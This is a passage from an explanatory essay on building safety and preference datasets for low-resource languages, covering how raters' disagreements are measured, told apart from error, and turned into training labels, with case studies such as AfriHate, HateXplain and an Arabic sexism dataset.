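Speakers can also shape a dataset by identifying what is harmful in their own society. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) gave native speakers of eight languages a list of harm categories and paid them to write prompts that a model ought to handle carefully. The speakers then labelled each harm as global, meaning people around the world would recognise it, or local, meaning it takes cultural or historical knowledge to understand fully. In one Filipino prompt, the user asks why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. A reader abroad might find the question merely odd without knowing that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out.

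About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local, from 19% of those in Arabic to 49% of those in Filipino. This variation may be due more to who wrote the prompts than to the languages. In English, 42% were local, which suggests that safety data written only in English can contain many harms specific to English-speaking countries. The "global" label is one speaker's guess about what the rest of the world would recognise.

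The speakers had no say in what counted as a good answer. Aakanksha and colleagues took 100 prompts per language and had one model produce variations on them. Two models then wrote responses, and GPT-4 chose the better one. The training covered all eight languages except Filipino and Serbian. In Hindi, for example, speakers' knowledge helped determine which harms the model learned to respond to, but GPT-4 determined whether a refusal, a lecture or an explanation was the better answer.

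Training only on local harms did not seem to make the model less safe in general. It reduced harmful answers to the global prompts by 77.8%, more than training only on global harms did. GPT-4 judged these answers too.

### Asking for an opinion or imposing a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, proposed the distinction between descriptive instructions, which invite raters' own views, and prescriptive ones, which impose a rule. To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had them all label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

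| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. The third group had an official-sounding question and a brief definition, but its members agreed no more than the people who gave personal opinions. Researchers who give raters a one-line definition of "offensive" may therefore believe they have applied a single standard when they have collected each rater's own.

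Röttger and colleagues think either approach can be right, depending on the purpose. Descriptive instructions suit a project meant to find out what people believe, but a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. Prescriptive instructions suit a project that needs one consistent policy, and they put that policy in writing so that outsiders can challenge it.

Few low-resource languages can supply hundreds of raters, which strengthens the case for labelling rules, as long as the community writes them. Forty speakers could spend a weekend arguing over what counts as abuse, and three raters could then apply their definition to ten thousand posts. The labels would reflect more people's views than if the three raters had followed their own instincts. But a local committee can leave people out, and no definition covers every case, so raters will sometimes have to use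 their own judgement.

Raters could also record which rule they applied to each post. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that projects normally lose this information, and proposes storing it with the label. Speakers who disagreed with a label could then see whether the problem was the rule or how the rater applied it.

ArabPref's annotators judged what people in their country generally consider appropriate. This makes good use of a small group, since one well-informed person can often describe a norm they dislike. But annotators may mistake the habits of their own class or city for those of the whole country.

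### Do binary choices flatten values?

Some critics object to the whole practice of learning values from comparisons. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found no definition of values in 79% of the papers, preferences used as a stand-in for values in 82%, and no statement of whose values were meant in 91%.

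Smart and colleagues trace the reliance on preferences to economics, which often treats people's choices as evidence of what they value. That makes values look like stable, individual quantities on a single scale. They argue that values get their meaning from particular situations and cultures, and that relying on preferences risks reducing them to binary choices. For example, what counts as modesty may depend on who is present and what happened last time, but a record that response A beat response B includes none of that context. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a brief from the Technical University of Munich, also questions whether a machine aligned with preferences is aligned with values.

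The review is good evidence that researchers neglect these questions, but it doesn't measure how much information a comparison loses. Its finer distinctions are also shaky. Two people read each paper, and they agreed only 52.8% of the time on whether it described values in a "thick" way, rooted in a social context, or a "thin" one. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard to reduce to two or three possible answers, which weakens some of their statistics but also illustrates their point.

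The reply is that comparisons are quick to make, easy to train on and consistent. A click takes seconds, and the median rater for Community Alignment completed 67 comparisons. Reward models and DPO can learn directly from pairs, whereas a recording of an elder explaining modesty would need a lot of work before it could be used for training. Comparisons should also be more consistent than scores, because a strict rater and a generous one may score the same response differently but still agree on which of two responses is better.

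The argument from cost is the strongest. The argument from consistency is weaker because *IndoPref* reports very high agreement on its five-point scores (an alpha of 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency) but no agreement figure for the raters' favourites. Judgements of modesty would probably vary more than judgements of fluency, whichever method a project used.

Comparisons can also capture more than the critics suggest if the prompts supply context. Asking only which of two greetings is better leaves out when each one is appropriate. If one prompt asks how a man should greet his aunt at a funeral and another asks how he should greet her in a family group chat, a rater can choose the formal greeting in one case and the casual one in the other. Together, the two choices record something about when formality matters. Raters can also give their reasons, as they did for 44% of the comparisons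 in Community Alignment.

Prompts like these need a writer who knows how the rules for a funeral differ from those for a group chat. When a language has only a few available speakers, an hour spent writing such prompts is probably more useful than another hour spent choosing between four replies that all begin the same way.

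## Telling rater error from a difference in values

Speakers who judge the same material often disagree. Suppose two of three Hausa raters call a joke harmless and the third calls it hateful. The third rater may have misread the joke, or may have understood it and have a stricter view of what is hateful. A project that discards every dissenting label as careless will remove some of the community's values from its data, but one that keeps them all will also train the model on raters' mistakes.

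### The item, the task and the rater

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces disagreement among raters to the item, the task and the raters themselves.

Some items have more than one reasonable reading. Koch and colleagues give the example of the Igbo phrase *nwanyi oma* ("good woman"), which one person may take as plain description and another as praise or a stereotype. Their raters agreed that 362 comments mentioned gender but reached no majority on whether the mention was positive, negative or neutral. Nigeria accounted for 306 of these comments.

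The task can also cause disagreement, for example through an unfamiliar rating scale. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored how subjective texts were. On 250 texts, the correlation between any two raters' scores was below 0.25. When two of the raters later scored the same texts again, their scores correlated at 0.678. Each rater's new scores matched the other rater's new scores more closely than their own old ones. The people and texts were the same, so some of the early disagreement probably came from raters not having settled on how to use the scale. The improvement may be overstated, because the 250 texts included some on which the raters had originally differed by more than 50 points, and disagreements that extreme rarely repeat.

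Raters can disagree because their values differ or because some of them make mistakes. Three people of differing gender and religiosity labelled ArMIS, a set of 964 Arabic tweets, for misogyny. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, report that the three raters' judgements differed systematically. But raters also make mistakes when they get tired, misunderstand words or rush to earn more.

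### Why low agreement need not mean error

Projects usually summarise disagreement in a single number. For two raters, the most common is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the proportion of items on which the raters agreed. Pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates.

Suppose rater A flags 33 of 100 comments as hateful, and rater B flags the same 33 plus 22 more. They agree on 78 comments, the 33 that both flagged and the 45 that neither flagged. By chance, both would flag 0.33 × 0.55, or about 18%, and neither would flag 0.67 × 0.45, or about 30%. Expected chance agreement, Pₑ, is therefore 0.483, and kappa is (0.78 − 0.483) / (1 − 0.483), or about 0.57.

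Neither rater need have made a mistake, though many researchers would call that moderate agreement and wonder what went wrong. If we ordered the comments from mildest to worst, B might start flagging at the 46th and A at the 68th. The table compares this with two raters who share a threshold but make random slips.

| | Different thresholds | Same threshold, random slips |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 33 | 33 |
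| Only A flags | 0 | 11 |
| Only B flags | 22 | 11 |
| Neither flags | 45 | 45 |
| Agreement | 78% | 78% |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Kappa is almost the same in both cases, so a project should also look at the direction of the disagreements. If one rater flagged nearly all the disputed items, a difference in threshold is more likely than carelessness, though B might have misunderstood the instructions and flagged all swearing. Disagreements in both directions can also be sincere, for example if A cares most about insults to religion and B about insults to women.

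Real raters can differ even more than A and B. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell when a new rater joined two existing ones. The new rater found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. In earlier rounds, the original pair may have developed a shared threshold that the new rater had no chance to learn.

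Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If two raters each flag five comments out of 100 and only two of those comments are the same, they agree on 94% of comments, but Cohen's kappa is 0.37. Randolph's version of kappa assumes that every label is equally likely by chance and gives 0.88 for the same data. *AfriHate* uses Randolph's version and reports scores from 0.46 to 0.81 across its languages. Comparing those scores with another project's Cohen's kappa would be misleading. James warns against this kind of comparison and notes that researchers have no universally accepted cut-offs for good agreement.

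### Clear test items

The easiest check is to mix in items that have an obvious answer. Some only test whether raters are reading, such as an instruction to pick a particular option. Others are real comments that anyone who follows the guidelines should label the same way. A rater who fails many of these probably isn't reading, doesn't know the language well, or has misunderstood the task.

A rater's score on clear items is a poor guide to how they will treat borderline cases. The raters for MuDAS, Bazaid and Zubiaga's collection of Arabic YouTube comments, got at least 95% of the clear items right, yet the share of comments that its three Moroccan raters called sexist ranged from 33.2% to 55.3%.

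Passing an attention check doesn't prove that a person is attentive either. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) discusses a survey in which people's results on four attention checks were only modestly correlated. It concludes that people who pass may not be representative of attentive people, and that adding more checks doesn't by itself solve the problem.

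Attention checks can also exclude careful raters. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a German hate speech project that required raters to pass 80% of attention checks, and excluded one who passed two out of three. With only three checks, a rater with a 90% chance of passing each one would miss the 80% threshold 27% of the time. The project also continued without a rater who passed the checks but had low agreement with the others on one question (an average kappa of 0.13). That person may have been confused, but low agreement alone can't show this, and removing people for it also removes those with unusual views.

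*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected judgements of AI-generated images, screened raters more carefully. Software flagged suspicious raters, and reviewers then read their answers and allowed for reasonable mistakes, such as choosing "unsure" on a test item. The software also flagged people who chose "not harmful" very often, because that was the right answer to the attention checks and they would have passed the checks even without looking at the images. A very tolerant rater would trigger the same flag, so the manual review was important.

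When the items are clear and the rules explicit, most disagreement may be error. For *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), raters applied detailed guidelines to test cases in several languages. Language experts reviewed the cases where most raters had departed from the expected label, and attributed the vast majority to raters failing to follow the guidelines. However, the expected labels had also come from the experts. Whoever picks the test items decides what counts as obvious, so a small project should first get several speakers to agree on those items.

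### Repeated items

A project can also show raters some items twice, far enough apart that they are unlikely to remember their first answer. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) recommends this to measure how stable labels are. According to Xu and Jurgens, that paper found that raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four tasks.

The rate at which raters contradict themselves is a useful baseline for disagreement between raters. If two raters have identical views and each mislabels 5% of items at random, each will contradict themselves on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of repeated items, and they will disagree with each other at the same rate. If they disagree on 22% of items, random mislabeling can explain less than half of that disagreement.

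Repeated items don't catch a mistake that a rater makes every time, such as reading an affectionate nickname as an insult. Someone who gave every translation 70 out of 100 would also be consistent, but their scores wouldn't separate good translations from bad ones. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) tested raters both on repeated items and on whether they scored good translations above bad ones. Eight raters failed the first test and 84 failed the second, although most of those 84 had quit early or done little work.

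### Timing records and the Setswana study

Timing records can expose annotators who work impossibly fast, but speed is a poor guide to subtler problems. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded when three students labelled each of about 3,500 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students, all native speakers studying African languages, worked about as quickly on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

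Agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student labelling the same tweet. The length of the tweet made almost no difference.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
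| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and treat borderline cases similarly. The later batches of tweets coincided with tests and end-of-semester preparation, and the students labelling them spread their work over more days. Two also began giving the same label to more tweets in a row, which suggests fatigue. The researchers expect much higher agreement on the same tweets with a better schedule.

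The 0.98, though, means that pairs of students chose different labels less than 2% of the time. I would expect three people working independently to disagree more often, because according to the same paper, Setswana political tweets are often indirect or ironic, which makes the line between negative and neutral ambiguous. The students couldn't see one another's labels in the software, but they labeled the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, so they may well have been sitting together and talking. If they were, the lower scores might be closer to their individual opinions.

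The time gap could also be a proxy for another factor, since the students labelled the early batches close together, soon after their training. The released timestamps make it possible to compare tweets within a single batch, which would help separate these explanations. A new project could set a short window for labelling each batch and shuffle the order separately for each rater, to limit fatigue and make conferring harder.

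### Written reasons

Asking raters to explain their labels helps distinguish error from a difference in values. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines variation as different labels given for valid reasons, and error as a label given for an invalid one. Four raters judged whether one English sentence followed from another and explained each label, producing 1,933 explanations for 500 items. They then judged whether their own and one another's explanations were valid. Fewer items had more than one label left after raters reviewed their own explanations, and fewer still after they reviewed one another's, so some apparent differences of interpretation had been errors.

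Peer review works better for checking logic than for checking moral judgements. If two secular raters reject a religious rater's reason for calling a joke hateful, they have only restated their disagreement with the label. Self-review is safer for value judgements because a rater who looks again and withdraws a label has found their own mistake, regardless of what anyone else thinks.

Asking raters for their reasons can also show disagreements that don't appear in their labels. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that people gave the same label for different reasons in about 13% of its dataset. Two raters might both call a post about a widow's remarriage offensive, one because it mocks widows and the other because it approves of them remarrying. A model trained only on the label would not learn this difference.

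Raters need time to explain their choices, and they can invent a plausible reason for a careless click. A project could save effort by asking for reasons on only a sample of items.

### A second panel

The most expensive check is to give the same items to a second panel from the same group. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) simulates this with English data by comparing two groups of raters with very similar backgrounds who judged the same items.

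If the second panel splits in the same way, the first panel's dissenter was probably not just careless. If a third of a language's speakers sincerely find a joke hateful, a panel of three will split over it 67% of the time. If everybody finds the joke harmless but each rater mislabels it by mistake 5% of the time, a panel will split only 14% of the time. A second split is thus nearly five times as likely when the disagreement is real.

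A single item is still weak evidence. Two panels of three raters judging the same joke would reach different majority verdicts 38% of the time, purely because of who happened to be on each panel. The project needs to look for a pattern across many items.

Asking a second panel can't show why people disagree, since an ambiguous joke would divide that panel too. If the same recruiter found both panels, their members may also misunderstand the same things. In a language with only five available speakers, it may be impossible to form a second panel.

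### The HateXplain study

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined disagreement in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 English posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They were not unanimous on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these (42.6%), no rater chose "normal", and they disagreed only about whether the post was offensive or hate speech.

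Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that raters have different thresholds for hate. To test whether raters had misread the posts, they compared the words each had highlighted as justification, dividing the number of words both raters in a pair had highlighted by the number either had. The result averaged 0.586 for pairs who gave different labels in these disputes and 0.568 for pairs who gave the same one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some pairs highlighted identical words but gave different labels.

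The highlighting is better evidence of a difference in values than the 42.6%. "Offensive" lies between the other two labels, so careless raters who were off by one step would also produce many disputes between it and its neighbours. If disputes were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels, a third would fall at this boundary anyway. The highlighting isn't decisive, because two raters can notice the same word and one can misunderstand it. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that, with only three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, they can't separate cultural differences from personal ones or from noise.

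They also trained three classifiers. The first learned the majority label, and its accuracy fell by about 22 points, from 80.1% on unanimous posts to 57.9% on contested ones. The second learned the proportion of raters who chose each label and did no better. The third learned to predict 106 individual raters and averaged the predictions. Its accuracy fell by 28 points, but it was less confident than the first when it got boundary cases wrong (0.495 compared with 0.710).

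Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that projects need to fix the problem during labelling. They recommend using raters from the communities the posts target and a graduated scale of harm. The scale might not reduce disagreement, since Xu and Jurgens report that finer scales tend to increase it.

The accuracy scores also don't clearly show that the later interventions failed. "Accuracy" here means matching the majority label, so a model that sides with the dissenter in a two-to-one split counts as wrong. If the dissenter was expressing a sincere view, a lower score isn't necessarily a worse result. Stronger evidence of a problem is that all three models sided with a minority rater on only about 30% of contested posts. The third model's result may be partly due to its averaging, which merges the individual views again.

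*AfriHate* uses almost the same three categories, so researchers with access to its individual judgements could repeat the analysis in African languages. The English result alone doesn't show how Hausa speakers separate these categories, or how much they disagree about it.

### How much demographics explain

A short questionnaire about people's backgrounds may not predict their thresholds, which also seem to depend on individual moral values. For *D3CODE*, Davani and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to judge how offensive English comments were. They found substantial differences between eight world regions, shaped by participants' individual moral values, such as the importance they gave to care, authority or purity. Xu and Jurgens summarise the finding as showing that moral values had a stronger influence than geography or culture. Because the comments were in English,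 the participants may have been unlike many of their neighbours. Few low-resource projects could make a similar comparison, and Koch and colleagues' three-person panels were too small to show whether demographics explained disagreement.

A difference between groups doesn't show what any one member thinks, and assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographics help predict individuals' ratings, using 111,780 toxicity judgements by 5,002 people in the United States. The basic model had a separate component for each rater, trained on that rater's own labels. A second version added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third kept the shared components but assigned people to groups at random.

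The model predicted individuals no better with real groups than with random ones. For women, the average scores out of 100 were 62.23 for the basic model, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random groups. Gender may still be relevant, because a person's past labels may already contain whatever information their gender would add. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) likewise found that people's own earlier labels were much more useful than demographics for predicting their judgements.

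A large difference between groups is little help in predicting individuals' answers. Suppose 60% of older speakers and 40% of younger ones find a greeting rude, and the groups are the same size. Guessing each person's answer from their age would be right 60% of the time, ten points better than tossing a coin. Two people from the same age group would agree 52% of the time, and two from different groups 48%. Age would account for only 4% of the variation in answers.

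Real data look similar. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed three datasets, including *D3CODE*. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same item. Raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than raters from different groups.

But demographics can still matter a great deal when a project chooses a panel. In the greeting example, the majority label would be "rude" 27% of the time with nine younger speakers and 73% of the time with nine older ones. Personal quirks tend to cancel out across a group while a shared difference remains, which is why Wang and colleagues found that demographic information helped more in predicting group averages than individual answers. Projects therefore have good reason to recruit raters of different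 ages, even though a rater's age is a poor reason to dismiss or excuse an unusual label.

The wording of an item often affects its rating more than the rater's background does. In two of the English datasets that Maurer and colleagues studied, no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own, and most of the clear effects came from the language of the comments. In one of them, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) also found that tweet content was the main source of variation, and that gender had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for differences between tweets.

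These averages can hide strong effects on particular topics. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which LGBTQ raters tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other raters did. A small team will probably learn more by comparing older and younger speakers on, say, fifty items about respect for elders than by testing for an effect of age across its whole dataset.

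## Turning several judgements into training labels

Once a project has decided that a disagreement is sincere, it still has to turn the judgements into training labels. In the earlier example of three Hausa raters judging a joke, A and B called it harmless and C called it hateful. The table shows what five methods would produce from those votes.

| Method | Training target for the joke |
|---|---|
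| Majority label | Harmless |
| Soft label | 67% harmless, 33% hateful |
| One output per rater | A: harmless. B: harmless. C: hateful |
| Clusters of raters | A and B's cluster: harmless. C's cluster: hateful |
| Chosen jury | The same three votes, plus information about each rater |

A majority label drops C's vote before training, so the model gets the same target as it would for a joke that all three raters found harmless.

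A soft label keeps the vote but not the voter. If p is the probability that the model gives to "hateful", training tries to minimise

loss = −(2/3) × log(1 − p) − (1/3) × log(p)

The loss is lowest when p is one third. A developer would get the same effect by putting the joke into the data three times, once with each rater's label. Either way, the model can't learn that C objects to jokes about religion while B objects to jokes about women, because each objection appears in the data only as one vote out of three.

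Giving each rater a separate output keeps that information. Everyone's labels train the main body of the model, but each rater also has a final layer trained only on their labels. The model then makes three predictions about any new joke, one for each rater. With clusters, raters who usually agree share an output.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) adds a step in which the developer decides who gets a vote. According to *AfriHate*, the word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. To judge a tweet containing it, a developer might give eight of twelve jury seats to southerners and four to northerners. The system fills the seats with raters drawn from the dataset, predicts how each would vote and averages the twelve predictions. It repeats this with new draws and reports the median of the averages. With the same data, giving northerners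 eight seats and southerners four could reverse the verdict.

Other methods give some raters' votes more weight than others. Xu and Jurgens trace these methods to a 1979 algorithm by Dawid and Skene, which estimates the correct labels and each rater's error rate together. A simple version starts from the majority labels, checks how often each rater matches them, gives more weight to raters who match more often, then recalculates the labels and repeats. A rater who matches the final labels 90% of the time gets over five times the weight of one who matches them 60% of the time. This works well if C is careless, but if C is the only woman on the panel and consistently sees insults that the men miss, the algorithm will score her as unreliable.

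### What voting does to a minority view

Suppose that 20% of a large pool of speakers would call the joke hateful and everyone else would call it harmless. With three raters picked at random, "hateful" wins if at least two of them belong to the 20%:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

| Raters per item | Chance that the 20% view wins | Average soft label for "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
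| 3 | 10.4% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 20% |

Across 1,000 jokes like this one, three raters would produce about 104 "hateful" labels, where one rater would produce 200. Hiring more raters gives a more reliable picture of what most people think, but it also removes more of the minority's view.

The soft label averages 20% only over many different draws of raters. Projects in small languages often have the same three people label everything. If the 20% hold their view consistently, there is a 51% chance that none of them is on the panel, and the soft labels will omit their view. There is a 38% chance that exactly one of them is on the panel, and their view will then get a third of the weight on every such joke instead of a fifth.

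Soft labels also make no difference to a decision if the developer ignores the extra information. A filter that blocks anything with a probability of "hateful" above 50% will not block a joke that the model correctly rates at 20%. To give the minority any influence, the developer has to act on lower probabilities too, perhaps by lowering the threshold for some topics or by having a chatbot mention that some listeners would take offence.

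### AfriHate's rule for ties

In eight of the languages in *AfriHate*, an annotator first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive. The organisers counted that annotator's initial label as a fourth vote, alongside those of three raters, when they worked out the majority label. Because the annotator was looking for hateful and abusive tweets, the extra vote probably favoured those labels. It can't have been decisive, though, because most of the Hausa tweets were still labelled neutral.

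Four people labelled each tweet in Amharic, Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya and Yorùbá, so the votes could split two against two. According to *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which several of *AfriHate*'s creators co-wrote, the "hate" label took priority in these ties.

The rule adds a norm that no rater supplied: a community in doubt should treat a tweet as hate. "Hate" needs only two votes to win over neutral, which needs three. If 20% of speakers consider a tweet hateful and the rest consider it neutral, "hate" wins 18.1% of the time, compared with 10.4% under an ordinary vote of three. If 40% consider it hateful, the minority's label wins 52% of the time.

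This may be a sensible norm where online hate leads to violence, because missing a real threat could be much worse than a false alarm. But false alarms also do harm. *AfriHate* describes censorship in the Global South by systems that flag keywords without regard to context. Politics was the most common target of hateful tweets in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya, so some of the ties may have involved harsh political criticism.

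The right rule for combining judgements depends on how the labels will be used. *AfriHate* says nobody should use models built on its data for automated removal, and that native or near-native speakers should stay involved. If such a speaker reviews every flagged tweet, a tie resolved as "hate" takes a minute of their time. If a developer uses the same labels to train a chatbot, the model may learn to refuse requests that resemble those tweets, with nobody reviewing the refusals.

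The effect of the rule on the final dataset is unclear. In Belay and colleagues' count, "hate" accounts for 45% of the Amharic labels, 46% of the Oromo and 60% of the Tigrinya, higher shares than in any other African language they list. But under the same rule, it accounts for only 13% of the Somali labels and 5% of the Yorùbá. The tweets themselves probably differ a great deal between languages. *AfriHate*'s individual labels are public, so anyone could count the ties and see how the dataset would change if they became "neutral" or stayed unresolved.

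### MuDAS and its nine raters

The best recent comparison of these methods outside English comes from MuDAS, which Bazaid and Zubiaga published in November 2026. It contains 6,731 YouTube comments: 2,257 in Saudi Arabic, 2,149 in Egyptian and 2,325 in Moroccan. The comments come from 68 videos on subjects such as marriage, work, inheritance and harassment, and Bazaid and Zubiaga sampled more heavily from those a language model identified as likely to be sexist. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not.

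The nine raters came from Prolific. In the first pilot round, the only requirement was residence in the country. Some participants' labels differed markedly from the others'. These participants included one with a different nationality and one national who was born and lived outside the region. Bazaid and Zubiaga then required raters to be nationals who were born in the country and currently lived there. After three pilot rounds, they chose two men and one woman for each dialect, all aged 20 to 31.

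The stricter requirements suit a dataset about how people raised in a country judge sexism. But they were introduced in response to unusual labels, and they exclude emigrants and immigrants, who read and write comments under the same videos. The age range also excludes the annotators' parents' generation. Even a project that aims to preserve disagreement has to decide whose to preserve. Under majority voting, the two men on each panel can also outvote the woman on any comment about women, though the individual labels would let a researcher count how often this happened.

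The raters split on 34.1% of the comments. In each split, two of the three pairs of raters disagreed, so a pair of raters disagreed on about 23% of all comments on average. When Bazaid and Zubiaga repeated 96 comments, raters contradicted their own earlier labels only 6.6% of the time, so random slips probably explain less than a third of the disagreement.

Bazaid and Zubiaga then fine-tuned two small Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each rater. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra without fine-tuning. They asked it to give a verdict, to predict how many of three raters would say "sexist", or to predict a particular rater's answer from eight of that rater's labels.

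The table below averages the results over the three dialects. Macro-F1 measures how well a model reproduces the majority labels, with equal weight on the "sexist" and "not sexist" classes and a perfect score of 1. The distance is twice the difference between the share of raters who said "sexist" and the share the model predicted, so lower is better.

| Model and measure | Majority label | Soft label | Per rater |
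|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic models, macro-F1 | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.755 |
| Arabic models, distance | 0.508 | 0.486 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, macro-F1 | 0.785 | 0.803 | 0.798 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, distance | 0.493 | 0.415 | 0.428 |

Keeping the individual judgements evidently did no harm, but it didn't help the Arabic models much. None of the 16 comparisons with majority-label training showed a clear change in macro-F1. The distance changed clearly in only five, improving in four and worsening in one.

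The average distance also hides a trade-off. Soft labels usually brought the Arabic models closer to the raters on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The same pattern would appear if a model simply became less sure of everything. For example, lowering the predicted probability of sexism from 90% to 70% reduces the distance from 0.47 to 0.07 on a comment that two of three raters called sexist, but increases it from 0.2 to 0.6 on a comment that all three called sexist.

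Models trained with soft labels or separate outputs could not reliably predict which comments would divide people. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the Arabic models were less certain about the contested one 60–67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 59–60% for a simple model based on word counts. GPT-5.6 Terra did no better than the word-count model on most of the tests. Developers therefore can't rely on these methods to determine when a chatbot should say "people disagree about this".

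Part of the difficulty is that three votes are a poor measure of whether a comment is controversial. If 20% of speakers find a comment sexist, a random panel of three will split over it only 48% of the time. Even a perfect model of the community would be marked wrong on many of these comments. A project could test the methods more fairly by having twenty people judge a few hundred of the comments, which is far cheaper than having them judge every comment.

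### Similar scores, opposite mistakes

GPT-5.6 Terra and the majority-label version of AraBERT had similar macro-F1 scores on the three dialects combined (0.799 and 0.771), but they made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.6 Terra mostly erred by calling comments sexist when the raters hadn't, while the Arabic models missed much more of the sexism that the raters saw.

Macro-F1 penalises flagging a harmless comment and missing a sexist one equally. Suppose that 50 of 100 comments are sexist. One model flags all 50 along with 20 harmless ones, and another flags 30 of the 50 and no harmless ones. Both have a macro-F1 of 0.79, although the first would annoy many innocent people and the second would let a lot of abuse through.

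The real models were less extreme. False alarms made up 71–86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, depending on the dialect, and 42–58% of the Arabic models' errors. The Arabic models missed 12–26% of the comments that all three raters had called sexist, compared with 3–11% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, a single person sorted 245 of the errors by subject. GPT-5.6 Terra made 89 false alarms that both Arabic models avoided. Of these, 35 were religious advice or advice on modesty, such as an Egyptian comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. Another 22 were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law. The Arabic models were more likely to miss sexism that contained no obvious insults, such as a Saudi comment about a wife's duty to obey and an Egyptian pharmacist's claim that most psychiatric drugs go to spinsters and divorced women.

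GPT-5.6 Terra received the same definition of sexism as the raters, so the definition alone can't explain the false alarms. In 23 of the 35 cases of religious or modesty advice, all three raters had said the comment wasn't sexist. The model may be biased against religious content, or it may classify these comments as many people elsewhere would, and the data can't separate these explanations. Older women in Cairo or Casablanca might also judge the comments as the model did, rather than as the raters did.

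A project that is short of raters for its alignment data might have the highest-scoring model do the labelling. A chatbot trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's labels could learn to treat ordinary religious advice as sexism, in a dialect whose speakers mostly don't see it that way. The model's labels would also match some speakers' judgements better than others'. On the Moroccan comments, it agreed 83–85% of the time with the two raters who called just over half the comments sexist, but only 73% with the third, who called 35% of them sexist.

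All the stronger models made more errors on contested comments (30–45%) than on unanimous ones (9–23%), and Muhumuza and colleagues found the same pattern with HateXplain. Both studies count any disagreement with the majority as an error. Bazaid and Zubiaga point out that a rater picked at random would disagree with the majority a third of the time on contested comments. In one group of 19 errors, the models had flagged derogatory generalisations about women that the majority considered acceptable. In 14 of those cases, one of the three raters had also called the comment sexist.

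### Grouping raters who agree

Separate outputs are hard to train when many people each label a little. Belay and colleagues try to solve this by grouping raters, using only anonymous IDs and the labels themselves. They tested the method on 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. It works as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each rater and a column for each text. Leave a gap wherever somebody didn't label a text.
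2. For every pair of raters, find the texts that both labelled and measure their agreement. For single labels, this is Cohen's kappa. Where a text can have several labels, such as "anger" and "fear", it is the number of labels both raters chose divided by the number that either chose.
3. Subtract each agreement score from 1 to get a distance, so raters who agree are close together.
4. Set the number of clusters to the smallest number of raters who labelled any one text, preferably an odd number, and use a standard algorithm (k-means) to put nearby raters together.
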